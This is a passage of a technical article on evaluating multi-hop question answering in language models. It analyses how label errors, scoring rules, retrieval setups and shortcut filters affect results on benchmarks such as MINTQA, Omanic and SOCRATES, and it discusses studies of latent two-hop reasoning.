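| Mobile | Mobile, Alabama | Wrong | Right | Right |
| AUD | Australian dollar | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
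| Mobile | Either Mobile or Birmingham | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Niger | Nigeria | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

Exact match penalises models for how they phrase their answers. With gold documents, Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.2% on AntiLeakBench's single-hop questions by exact match but 66.2 on F1, and 86.7% when the questions were multiple choice. Accepting aliases helps, but it can be too lenient. AntiLeakBench accepts "The Hoops" for Queens Park Rangers, although Celtic fans use the same nickname for their club.

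Marking a response correct whenever it contains the expected answer string favours models that write a lot. A model that writes out its reasoning may mention the right answer among several candidates, settle on a wrong one and still get the point. A chain of thought can therefore raise a score without improving the final answer. Scoring only a clearly marked final answer would prevent this.

A judge handles different wordings best, but it also makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues give the judge only the answers that exact match has rejected, so its mistakes can raise a score but never lower it. Adding the judge raised the accuracy of the 14 systems they tested by 2.4 to 10.2 points.

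The gain was smallest for GPT-4o when it was given the relevant facts, probably because it copied names with their spelling in the knowledge graph. This distorts the comparison between answering from memory and answering from documents.

| GPT-4o on KGQAGen-10k | Exact match | With judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45.3% | 54.2% |
| With the supporting facts | 82.5% | 84.9% |
| Difference | 37.2 points | 30.7 points |

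By exact match, the facts appear to be worth 37 points, but about 6.5 of those come from spelling and phrasing.

### How label errors add up

Wrong labels put a ceiling on the score. If a share *ε* of the labels is wrong and the model never happens to give a wrong label's answer, then a model with true accuracy *a* scores:

*S* = *a*(1 − *ε*)

A perfect model would therefore score 97.3% on a set with AntiLeakBench's multi-hop error rate and 49.3% on one with CWQ's. Differences between models shrink in the same proportion. If only 57% of labels are correct, two models with true accuracies of 95% and 85% score about 54% and 48%, so a ten-point lead shrinks to 5.7 points.

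A longer chain has more facts that could be wrong. If each fact is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, and any wrong fact makes the answer wrong, then the share of correct labels after *k* hops is (1 − *e*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The table shows this share for the error rate in AntiLeakBench's single-hop questions and for an error rate of 10%.

| Wrong facts | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
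|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 96.7% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 87.4% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.9% | 65.6% |

If 10% of the facts behind the questions are wrong, a model that would otherwise answer 90% of questions correctly, regardless of the number of hops, scores 81% on one-hop questions and 59% on four-hop ones. A researcher could easily mistake this 22-point drop for a failure to reason over long chains.

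In practice the loss may be smaller, because some errors, such as the wrong European country in the SEOlytics chain, don't change the answer. AntiLeakBench's annotators also found no more errors in multi-hop questions than in single-hop ones, although 100 questions of each kind are too few to be conclusive.

The best protection against wrong answer labels is to check a sample of questions at each chain length by hand, against current sources outside Wikidata, and to report the label error rate for each length. Researchers can then compare the drop in a model's accuracy on longer chains with the drop that label errors alone would cause.

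## Running the test so that missing knowledge is not mistaken for failed reasoning

Even with correct labels, a wrong answer may come from a missing fact, a poor search, or a failure to plan the steps or link the facts. Testers can tell these causes apart by asking the same model the same questions under several conditions and comparing the scores.

### Six ways to ask the same question

| Condition | What the model gets |
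|---|---|
| Closed book | "Who coaches the team that Lionel Messi plays for?" |
| Single hops | "Which team does Messi play for?" and, separately, "Who coaches Inter Miami?" |
| Sub-questions | The full question and its steps: "Which team does Messi play for? Who coaches that team?" |
| Retrieval | The full question and whatever pages a search returns |
| Gold documents | The full question and the articles that contain the two facts |
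| Gold documents and sub-questions | The full question, its steps and the articles |

In the single-hop condition, the second question names Inter Miami so that a model can answer it correctly even if it gets the first hop wrong. The supplied sub-questions must not name the club, because that would give away the first answer.

The runs with and without documents should otherwise be identical, including the scoring rule and whether the model may write out a chain of thought. If the model could write one only when it had the documents, a higher score could come from the extra reasoning.

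### What the differences mean

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 two-hop questions about new facts and gets these results:

| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| Closed book | 4 |
| Closed book with sub-questions | 5 |
| Retrieval | 38 |
| Gold documents | 80 |
| Gold documents and sub-questions | 89 |
| Each hop alone, with its gold document | 95 |

The closed-book score is 76 points below the score with gold documents, so most of the closed-book failures come from missing knowledge. The score with retrieval is 42 points below the score with gold documents, because the search either missed the right pages or returned them among distracting ones.

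The sub-questions add one point without documents and nine points with them. The model has some trouble working out the steps, but a closed-book test hides this because the model lacks the facts anyway.

The last row gives a target for the full questions. If errors on the two hops are independent, a model that links facts perfectly should answer 0.95 × 0.95 = 90% of them. This model answers 80%, or 89% when given the sub-questions. Its remaining weakness is therefore in planning the steps, since it reads and combines the facts well once it has them.

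Testing each hop closed-book matters more for rare facts, because a model may know them. The tester can keep only the questions whose hops the model answers correctly one at a time, then count how many of those it also answers in full (its composability).

A high score with gold documents still needs checking. Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, warn that models with strong results on existing multi-hop datasets may be relying on memory or on shortcuts. Using new facts guards against reliance on memory. To check for shortcuts, the tester can remove one gold document and ask the question again; if the model still answers correctly, it didn't need that document.

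Testers can also put new facts into a model's weights by training it further. Yang (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, compares this approach with retrieval and concludes that retrieval is important when a question needs outside facts or a combination of facts. Further training adds a possible cause of failure, because the model may not store the facts properly.

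### MINTQA without documents

He and colleagues ran most of these conditions on 22 models available in 2024, from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The version of the study they published in July 2026 also covers 22 models, and groups the tests into three strategies: answering from memory, retrieving once, and retrieving over several steps. The scores below come from the 2025 version and are a historical record, since developers have replaced all of the leading models in it.

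In the closed-book condition, He and colleagues prompted the models to answer directly and as briefly as possible. The models therefore had to reason latently on multi-hop questions, and the scores don't show how well they could have done with a written chain of thought. The researchers expected a chain of thought to help little because the models lacked the facts. This is reasonable for new facts but less so for rare ones, which models often store but can recall only after some reasoning.

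On one-hop questions from MINTQA-pop, GPT-4o scored 77.79% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.42%. On one-hop questions from MINTQA-ti, GPT-4o scored 21.17% and Llama-3.2-1B scored 7.78%.

GPT-4o's one-hop score on MINTQA-pop gives a rough prediction for three-hop and four-hop questions, if the hops are independent:

0.7779<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.47

0.7779<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.37

The actual scores, 20.03% and 16.41% (apparently also GPT-4o's), are less than half of these. The comparison has several problems, so we can't conclude from it that the whole shortfall comes from a failure to link facts.

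The facts inside the chains may be harder than the facts in the one-hop questions. A model that got an average of 58.5% on each hop would score 20% on three-hop questions even if it never failed to link the hops. One MINTQA-pop chain goes from the Cuzco Department to Peru, then to Lima, and then to the body of water beside Lima, for which the stored answer is the Rímac River. A model that answers "the Pacific Ocean" is also correct, since Lima is on the coast, but it gets no credit. If many chains end like this, the lost points come from single hops rather than from linking them.

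Other problems make the prediction too low. A model that correctly answers one question about a well-covered country will probably answer the next one correctly too, so its correct answers are concentrated in certain chains. Suppose it gets 98% of hops right in half of the chains and 58% in the other half. The average is 78%, but the expected three-hop score is (0.98<sup>3</sup> + 0.58<sup>3</sup>) / 2, or about 57%, compared with 47% if its accuracy were 78% in every chain. A model can also guess the last answer correctly when it can't answer the earlier hops.

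It is better to compare a model's answers to full questions with its answers to the individual hops in those same questions. MINTQA includes a sub-question for every fact, so a tester can ask each one separately and check whether the model fails full questions whose sub-questions it answers correctly.

### Old facts in the set meant to test new ones

All 22 models scored lower on MINTQA-ti questions made entirely of old facts than on questions made entirely of new ones. GPT-4o, for example, scored 14.73% on the old facts and 22.89% on the new ones. This suggests that newness is not the main reason for the low scores on MINTQA-ti.

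He and colleagues attribute the higher scores on all-new questions to the number of easy one-hop questions in that group. This is a fair point, and the paper doesn't give one-hop scores for old and new facts separately. But the published figures do set a limit on how well GPT-4o can have done on the old ones:

1. The rounding of the percentages implies that there are 2,851 all-old questions and 3,010 all-new ones.
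2. MINTQA-ti has 3,949 one-hop questions, each of which is either old or new. At most 3,010 can be new, so at least 939 are old.
3. GPT-4o answered 14.73% of the 2,851 all-old questions, which is 420.
4. Even if all 420 were one-hop questions, its score on old one-hop questions was at most 420/939, or 45%.

That is still 33 points below its one-hop score on MINTQA-pop, probably mostly because these facts are obscure. Their age can't explain the difference, since they were in Wikidata by June 2021, more than two years before GPT-4o's cutoff.

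The questions support this explanation. *MintQA Ti v0.1*, a copy of the set on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, includes questions about where Sara Kahlenberg died (Theresienstadt concentration camp) and which country Otoi Creek is in (New Zealand), and neither fact became true between 2021 and 2024.

Some items are also faulty. One sub-question about an "old" fact asks what Geoffrey Howe created, and the stored answer is June Mendoza. Mendoza was a portrait painter, and the Wikidata entry is apparently for a painting of Howe, the British politician. More knowledge would not lead a model to that answer. Asking each hop separately helps to find such items, because every model fails the faulty hop.

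### Sub-questions that give away the answer

MINTQA's sub-question results appear to separate planning from knowledge. The table shows the scores for Llama-3.1-8B without documents.

| Llama-3.1-8B | MINTQA-pop | MINTQA-ti |
|---|---|---|
| Full question only | 34.83% | 12.83% |
| With sub-questions that it wrote itself | 37.28% | 9.82% |
| With correct sub-questions | 70.69% | 23.75% |

On MINTQA-pop, the model scored 33 points higher with correct sub-questions than with its own. On MINTQA-ti, its score stayed low at 23.75%, although this was the best result of the 19 models in this test. He et al. conclude that splitting a question into steps helps a model use facts it has learned but can't make up for missing ones.

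The conclusion is plausible, but the smaller gain in points is weak evidence for it. If the chance of a correct answer is the chance of having the facts multiplied by the chance of linking them, then doubling the chance of linking doubles the score, whether from 10% to 20% or from 35% to 70%. Llama-3.1-8B's score roughly doubled on both sets compared with the full question alone.

The wording of the sub-questions is a more serious problem. For the capital of the country that contains Gmina Szypliszki, the published sub-questions are "In which country is Gmina Szypliszki located?" and "What is the capital of Poland?", so the second contains the answer to the first. If the models received the sub-questions in this form, they could reach the final answer using only the last one.

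The scores suggest that this happened. With correct sub-questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.69% on MINTQA-pop as a whole, well above its 50.42% on the one-hop questions. A question that needs two or three facts should not be easier than one that needs a single fact. But if answering requires only the last fact, a high score is unsurprising, because so many of these chains end with a capital city.

This condition is therefore closer to a single-hop test of the last fact than to a test of planning. On that reading, the 23.75% on MINTQA-ti mostly measures what share of the final facts the model knew. Replacing "Poland" with "that country" would fix the problem.

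### Retrieval and gold documents in MINTQA

For the retrieval condition, He and colleagues turned Wikidata entries into short passages, each listing the facts about one entity. The search system gave the model the five passages that best matched the question. Retrieval raised accuracy on MINTQA-ti by an average of 30%, which appears to mean 30 percentage points.

Since the passages came from the same Wikidata snapshots as the questions, every fact needed for an answer was available to the search. Even so, the search found a smaller share of the needed passages as the number of hops grew. This would be expected from a single search on the full question. A search for the coach of Messi's team easily finds Messi's page but may miss Inter Miami's, because the club's name isn't in the question.

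Gold passages removed this obstacle and raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy by 25 points over its average across the seven search systems. With them, the model could answer at least a quarter of the questions it failed with an average search.

Jie He and colleagues also let models decide when to search. Each model split the question into sub-questions, gave a brief answer to each and marked it "certain" or "uncertain". The program searched only when the model marked an answer "uncertain". The table compares two models on MINTQA-ti with keyword search.

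| Model | Sub-questions with a search | Score | Score with no search allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 3.3% | 10.7% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.5% | 52.0% | 16.7% |

Ministral-8B scored 10.7% with retrieval available, but it hardly ever searched, so this is effectively a closed-book score. Comparing it with Llama's 52.0% would mostly measure how confident the two models were. In a separate test, GPT-4o was also overconfident, choosing to answer 69.2% of the MINTQA-ti sub-questions directly instead of searching. Testers should therefore report how often each model searched and include a run in which the program always searches.

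When given both the correct sub-questions and the gold passages, models scored over 90% on both sets. This result is a useful check on the benchmark because it shows that most questions are answerable and most labels match the passages. It is much weaker evidence of multi-hop reasoning, because each sub-question names its entity and the model only has to find one fact at a time in a passage that lists facts. He and colleagues acknowledge that real documents are more complex than their passages and that their setup may overestimate how well retrieval works.

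### New facts and a live search engine

*LIVESEARCHBENCH* used live Google results and gave the models at most three passages per search. The table shows average scores on its two batches of questions.

| Models and method | 2021 batch | 2025 batch |
|---|---|---|
| Two 3-billion-parameter models, all methods | 28.8% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, all methods | 35.1% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, closed book | 20.9% | 7.0% |
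| Qwen2.5-14B, standard retrieval | 52.8% | 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained to search | 54.8% | 28.4% |

The first two rows mix closed-book scores with search scores, so they don't measure either memory or search on its own. They also give the three difficulty levels equal weight, although level 1 has 150 questions and level 3 has 50. Weighting every question equally changes the 3-billion-parameter scores to about 33.6% and 13.5%.

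The separate rows are more informative because they show that the gap between Qwen2.5-14B's scores on the two batches widened from 14 points closed-book to 26 with standard retrieval. If missing knowledge were the only difference between the batches, a good search should have brought the scores close together. All four models also gained more percentage points from search on the 2021 batch. The paper describes the benefit of retrieval as larger on the 2025 batch, which is true only in relative terms.

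One possible reason is that the search engine found little about the newer facts. The researchers suspect "sparse coverage in external indexes" for the obscure entities in the level 1 questions. They don't report how often the retrieved passages contained the answer, and they didn't run the questions with gold documents.

How often the search returns the answer greatly affects what the scores mean. With standard retrieval, Qwen2.5-14B answered 34.7% of the level 1 questions in the 2025 batch. If the search returned the answer for 40% of those questions, the model used it about 87% of the time, but if the search returned it for 80%, the model used it only about 43% of the time. Both figures assume that no correct answers came from memory. Saving the retrieved passages and checking them for the answer would show which figure is closer to the truth.

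Another method, Search-o1, lets the model decide when to search. Qwen2.5-14B scored 21.1% and 8.3% with it, barely above its closed-book scores. The model may have searched rarely, as Ministral-8B did, or made poor use of what it found.

The 2025 questions may also be harder. One way to rule this out is to give the same questions to models with different cutoffs. *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with two sets of questions from March 2024. When asked for Denis Villeneuve's latest film, the two older models answered *Dune* (2021), while the newest correctly answered *Dune: Part Two* (2024).

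| Closed-book accuracy | Qwen2-72B (cutoff June 2023) | Qwen2.5-72B (October 2023) | Qwen3-32B (mid-2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, all questions | 24.4% | 34.3% | 43.9% |
| Films, fast-changing facts | 5.4% | 15.6% | 22.3% |
| Sport, all questions | 16.2% | 23.8% | 32.7% |
| Sport, fast-changing facts | 3.8% | 11.6% | 27.4% |

Lin and colleagues argue that general ability can't explain these gains, because the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better answer, rose by only 6.7%. That percentage means little, since the rating scale has no natural zero. Comparing the rows of the table is a better test, because fast-changing facts should benefit most if later training data are responsible. In sport, the gain on these facts from the oldest model to the newest was 23.6 points, compared with 16.5 for all questions. For films, it was slightly smaller, at 16.9 points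 compared with 19.4. The newer models probably knew more about both recent and older films.

### Scoring each step

It is hard to tell much from a low average score about where recent, stronger models fail, so it helps to score each step of the same question. *Omanic* does this with 967 four-hop questions that human reviewers checked. It builds them from MuSiQue questions and Wikidata facts, adds a step that involves arithmetic, and gives four options for each step and for the full question. The models answer without documents. They include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose developers have since released stronger models.

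The table gives the accuracy at each step, the product of the four step scores, and the actual score on the full question, all in per cent.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product | Full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 85.6 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 41.7 | 49.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 90.6 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 68.5 | 47.9 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, direct | 89.4 | 87.4 | 86.0 | 66.2 | 44.5 | 44.9 |
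| GPT-5.4, chain of thought | 93.8 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 79.6 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, chain of thought | 93.6 | 95.9 | 93.4 | 80.1 | 67.1 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, chain of thought | 94.4 | 96.3 | 91.7 | 78.4 | 65.4 | 72.6 |

Every model did at least as well on the full questions as the product predicts. This is the opposite of the MINTQA result and, on its face, suggests that the models lost no accuracy in linking the facts.

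The product is a poor guide here, though. A model that makes a mistake at some step can still pick the right final option one time in four. The step scores also seem to come from runs in which the model's own answers carried over to the next step, since the average error at step 4 in the direct rows is 33.1% and the paper gives 33.0% for such runs. One early mistake then lowers several of the scores, which makes the product too low. Lucky guesses on the steps raise the product.

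Grouping the questions by how many steps the model got wrong reveals failures that don't show up in the averages, because models also got credit for questions on which they had missed a step. When models got all four steps right, they answered only about 60% of the full questions correctly without a chain of thought, and 21.9 points more with one. If the 60% figure held for GPT-5.4 and the product were accurate, only about 25 of its 49 points would come from questions on which it got every step right.

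When three of the four steps were wrong, a chain of thought made almost no difference (−0.7 points). The researchers call this a "knowledge floor", meaning that writing out the reasoning helps only if the model has enough of the facts. But the chain-of-thought rows in the table show that accuracy on the single steps improved as well, with GPT-5.4 rising from 66.1% to 79.6% on step 4. Some of the gain on the full questions therefore comes from better recall or arithmetic within a step, and the rest from linking the steps.

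Multiple choice also makes it harder to tell whether a model knows a fact. Suppose that GPT-5.4 guesses at random among the four options whenever it doesn't know the answer. If *a* is its accuracy on a step, the share that it really knows is:

*k* = (*a* − 0.25) / 0.75

For step 4, this gives 55% instead of 66%. Multiplying the four values of *k* gives 29%, compared with 42% for the raw scores. About 30% of the questions on which GPT-5.4 appears to know every step would then include at least one lucky guess, and a failure on one of those questions could come from missing knowledge. Open-ended answers would avoid most lucky guesses but bring back the problem of wording. With a chain of thought, GPT-5.4 scored 70.8% on the full questions in multiple-choice format and only 27.1% by exact match.

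*Omanic* also measures how far errors spread. Models' average error on step 4 was about 28% when they were given the correct answers to the earlier steps and 33% when they had to rely on their own, so most of the difficulty lies in step 4 itself.

The researchers take this as a sign that later steps are inherently more fragile, but it may result from how they built the questions. One question requires the model to identify who wrote the play *Candida* (George Bernard Shaw) and which country he came from (Ireland). A separate step asks how many three-person committees seven candidates can form, which is 35. Step 4 then asks which Irish party was founded 35 years before 1968. This counts as a single hop, but the model has to subtract 35 from 1968 and then recall that Fine Gael was founded in 1933.

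## Testing whether models can combine facts they already know

A tester can use well-known facts instead of new ones if the combination is obscure. For example, a model may know that Natalie Portman was born in 1981 and that Elias Canetti won that year's Nobel Prize in Literature, but hardly anyone has had a reason to write about Portman and Canetti together. If the model can name who won the literature prize in the year Portman was born, it probably linked the two facts itself.

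### Composability

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 two-hop questions, and also asks about each single fact, with these results:

| | Full question right | Full question wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both single facts right | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| At least one single fact wrong | 4 | 36 | 40 |

Composability is the score on the first row alone, where the model knows both facts. It is 24/60, or 40%, while the overall score is 28%. If the model learned more facts but got no better at linking them, its overall score would rise and its composability would stay about the same.

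The four correct answers in the second row are suspicious, because the model lacked a fact that it needed. It probably guessed, or had stored the combination whole. These answers make up 10% of their row, and the first row probably contains some like them. If the model links the facts in a share *s* of the 60 questions, and shortcuts give it 10% of the rest, then:

0.40 = *s* + 0.10 × (1 − *s*)

This gives *s* = 1/3, so about 20 of the 24 correct answers came from linking. Even 20 may be an overestimate, because well-known facts are more likely than obscure ones to appear together in the training data.

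### With and without written steps

If the model writes "Portman was born in 1981" before it answers, the year becomes part of the text it reads, so the second hop is an ordinary single-hop question. If it has to answer without writing anything first, it must find the year and use it inside the network. Testers therefore measure composability with and without written steps, and call the second kind latent composability.

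A high score with a chain of thought shows that the model understands the questions and that most of the labels are right. If the model above answered 55 of the 60 questions with a chain of thought, its score of 24 without one would suggest that it has trouble linking facts internally. Calderon and colleagues found that a chain of thought also helps models recall single facts, but that matters less here because the 60 questions use only facts the model recalled directly.

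To test models without written steps, Yang and colleagues told them to fill in a blank and write nothing else, and discarded any answer in which the model named the bridge entity first.

### How SOCRATES removes shortcuts

Yang and colleagues used this design for SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 unfinished sentences built from Wikidata facts that don't change over time. Their paper's running example asks for the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth. The answer is the United States, which is also where Johansson was born, so a model could get it right without thinking about 1984 at all. SOCRATES excludes such questions. Its main filters are:

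1. Drop a question if another well-known relation links the first entity to the answer, as with Johansson.
2. Ask two language models to guess a person's or university's country from the name alone, and drop the question if either succeeds. The University of Washington goes, but Natalie Portman, born in Israel, stays.
3. Drop a question if the first entity and the answer appear together, under any of their listed names, in any of about 4.8 billion documents.
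4. During the test, replace the name with "the person" and ask again. If the model answered the original correctly and still gives the right answer, drop the question for that model.

The third filter cut roughly 100,000 candidates to 32,000, and the researchers then sampled from the largest categories. When they left out these precautions but kept the same mix of question types, measured latent composability was about three times as high. They also found that for 85% of the questions in Compositional Celebrities, an older two-hop dataset, the first entity and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single text collection.

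The fourth filter probably makes the scores slightly too low, because it removes guessable questions only if the model got them right. In the example above, removing six such questions would reduce composability from 40% (24/60) to 33% (18/54), even if the model had linked the facts in some of those six.

### Countries and years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models from 2024 and earlier. The two best gave these results without written steps:

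| Latent composability | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Bridge entity is a country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Bridge entity is a year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's composability over all questions was 92.8%. Telling Claude to think step by step "only internally" didn't help (6.1%).

The overall scores are low mainly because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions go through a year. Only 166 go through a country, since the third filter removed most of the other country questions. With equal numbers of the two types, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%, so an overall score for latent reasoning depends as much on the mix of questions as on the model. The country score also depends heavily on one kind of question, since in 101 of the 166 the model has to name the national anthem of the country where a university is located.

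Missed co-occurrences probably don't explain the high country scores. Removing country questions whose first entity and answer appeared together in a Google search lowered composability by only a relative 3%, though only five models had enough questions left to measure. Yang and colleagues speculate that facts about countries appear in combination more often in training data.

A model might also answer through indirect association. Text about a South Korean university mentions Seoul, Korean surnames and Korean companies, so a model could associate the university with Korean things in general, including the anthem, even if no document names both the university and the anthem. Whether this counts as finding the bridge entity is partly a matter of definition. No similar associations link people born in 1981 to Elias Canetti.

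An experiment on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, offers some evidence that the model does find the country. The researchers copied the model's internal state at the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" into an unrelated prompt, then checked whether the model named the bridge entity. It did so more often when the entity was a country than when it was a year.

### Teaching models invented facts

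No filter can fully account for training data that developers keep secret. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by teaching models invented facts. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They made 693 such pairs of facts and fine-tuned four models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, with 30 wordings of each question. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn the task. They then tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243 pairs.

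The models had learned the single facts and did well with a chain of thought, but they scored at chance without one. The researchers also measured the probability that Llama and Qwen gave to the right city, and it was about the same as for cities taken at random from the other answers.

One possible cause is that the network stores the facts in the wrong order. A language model passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers, so if the fact about Russ sits in a later layer than the fact about Hay, the model finds Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But about half of the pairs should be in the right order by chance, so accuracy should be near 50% if this were the only obstacle. Training the first facts into earlier layers and the second facts into later ones made no real difference, and neither did an extra training signal that encouraged the model to represent the bridge entity partway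 through the network.

Llama 3 8B did answer some questions correctly when both facts appeared in the same training document, and also when the prompt contained both facts along with facts about ten other sets of characters. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model trained on both facts in one document could learn a direct association between Russ and Showing, so the same-document result is weaker evidence that the model combined the two facts.

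In the last experiment, they invented only the first fact in each pair and used a real one for the second. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite programming language. The model knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps. If all its correct answers used real facts it knew, its composability was about 0.20/0.65, or 31%.

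The researchers consider this definitive evidence of latent reasoning, because no text in the training data could have linked an invented person to the creator of Scala. That holds only if the names contain no clues. One of their examples gives Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth as Finland, which a model might guess because Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, though a favourite programming language is hard to guess from a name.

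The first version of the study, from 2024, had the blunter title *The Two-Hop Curse*. A reader who saw only the results for fully invented facts could easily have concluded that language models can't combine separately learned facts at all without writing out the intermediate steps.

### Why fine-tuned facts may behave differently

During pretraining, the first stage of training on general text, a real fact appears in many contexts, but Balesni and colleagues presented each invented fact in 30 wordings from fixed templates. Fine-tuning may therefore store facts in a form that a model can repeat but can't easily combine with other facts.

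That can't be the whole explanation, since Llama did build on the invented fact about Nadia. How the model has to use the fact may matter. In the successful experiment, the invented fact always came first, so the model used it to produce "Scala" and then looked up something it had learned in pretraining. In the failed one, the model had to look up a fine-tuned fact starting from "Hay", a name it had produced internally rather than read in the question. The researchers suggest that an internal representation that works for producing a name may not work for looking up facts about it. An experiment with a real first fact and an invented second one would help test this.

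Learning facts in pretraining isn't enough for a model to combine them either. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models answered up to 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's closest friend was born.

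The researchers then added text that combined two facts, but only for some of the people. The best mixture raised the score for that group to 76%, while the score for everyone else stayed at 1–2%. Even in that group, the models may have memorised the combinations whole, because some of the added text referred to a friend without giving the name, as the questions did. Text that always named the friend had no effect when used alone. Scores on three-hop questions stayed at about 1%, which also suggests that the models had not learned a general method. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the added text probably taught associations specific to each person. Their largest model had 774 million parameters, so a much larger one might behave differently.

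The two studies suggest that a model can use a bridge entity internally if the entity appeared in many contexts during training, as Scala did, but not if it appeared only in a few formulaic sentences. The country results in SOCRATES fit this idea, but the year results don't, because 1981 is a familiar year. Retrieving the bridge entity may also not be enough, since research summarised in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) has found that later layers often fail to use a bridge entity that the model has correctly retrieved.

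### Chains of numerical facts

A more recent dataset connects real facts through numbers. One of its questions is which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Longer questions might go from a number to the winner of an award in the corresponding year, and then to the day of the month of that person's birth.

The dataset has several rules against guessing and shortcuts:

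- Each type of question has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one scores below 5%. The same applies to the intermediate answers.
- The facts in a chain have little to do with each other.
- Every step needs a real lookup. "The 17th US president" is too easy, because the phrase so often appears next to Andrew Johnson's name.
- No question uses the same kind of step twice.

The table shows scores when the model has to answer immediately, without written reasoning. "Filler" means the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. Each figure for GPT-4 is the highest of its scores with filler, with the question repeated five times, and with neither. As a check, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

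| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

These plain accuracy scores are close to composability for a model that knows nearly all the individual facts, but the check on single hops covered only Opus 4.5. GPT-4 probably lacked some of the facts, so part of the improvement since then may come from newer models knowing more of them.

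Gemini's scores up to three hops are consistent with each link between facts succeeding independently about 60% of the time. A three-hop question has two links, so Gemini should answer 0.60 × 0.60 = 36% of them correctly, close to its actual 34%. The same calculation predicts about 22% on four-hop questions, but every model scored at or near chance on these. This could mean that the models run out of layers before they finish the chain.

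Models seem to struggle most when they have to use a result they worked out internally to look up another fact. Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% on questions that asked for the sum of two facts, such as uranium's atomic number plus Euler's age at death, but 7.3% when it had to name the element whose atomic number was such a sum. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. As with the invented characters, linking facts was much easier when they were in the prompt. When the prompt contained lookup tables for every step and repeated the question, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

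### Filler text and hidden reasoning

Counting to 300 gives the network more positions at which to compute, though it adds no information about Tesla or radon. At each number, the model can process the question again, and later positions can use the results. Repeating the question works about as well. In an ordinary network, filler doesn't lengthen the longest possible chain of internal steps. When the model writes down an intermediate answer and reads it back, a result from the last layer can return to the first. Filler doesn't allow this because its text is fixed in advance.

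Filler raised Gemini's and Opus 4's two-hop scores by 14 points each, so failure without filler is weak evidence that a model can't link the facts. Scores also depend on which facts are tested. On an easier set of two-hop questions, Opus 4 with filler scored 52%, up from 31%, while Gemini fell to 53%.

The Gemini results have a further weakness, because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. The tester supplied the beginning of Gemini's reply and counted an answer as wrong if the reply included any reasoning. The company's servers might still have run some reasoning without returning it, though the tester thought it less than 10% likely that this had seriously inflated the scores. A limit of 20 tokens per reply left little room for hidden reasoning, and removing the limit barely changed the results. Gemini's near-chance score on four-hop questions is also evidence against hidden reasoning,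 since written reasoning should have made those questions easy.

### GPT-6 Astra

In 2026, Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 handwritten prompts, nearly all multi-hop questions. The models had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens. Astra never did worse than Sol. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle about four or five hops, even when some facts are fairly rare, and Sol about two or three.

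Four of the questions end with the same steps. Starting from a capital city whose airport bears an inventor's name, the model has to count the letters in that person's surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Each question in the table adds a step to the start of the previous question.

| Starting point | Added step | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | None | 100% | 30% |
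| The Danube | Find the capital farthest downstream | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | Find the longest river through the city | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein | Find his birth city | 20% | 0% |

Astra's scores fall as the chain gets longer, as expected if it works through the steps. But each percentage comes from asking a single question 20 or 50 times, so it measures how reliably the model answers that question and may not apply to similar ones. The 20% in the last row is also close to the score that guessing could produce. Most surnames have four to nine letters, and a random choice among the six corresponding elements would be right about 17% of the time.

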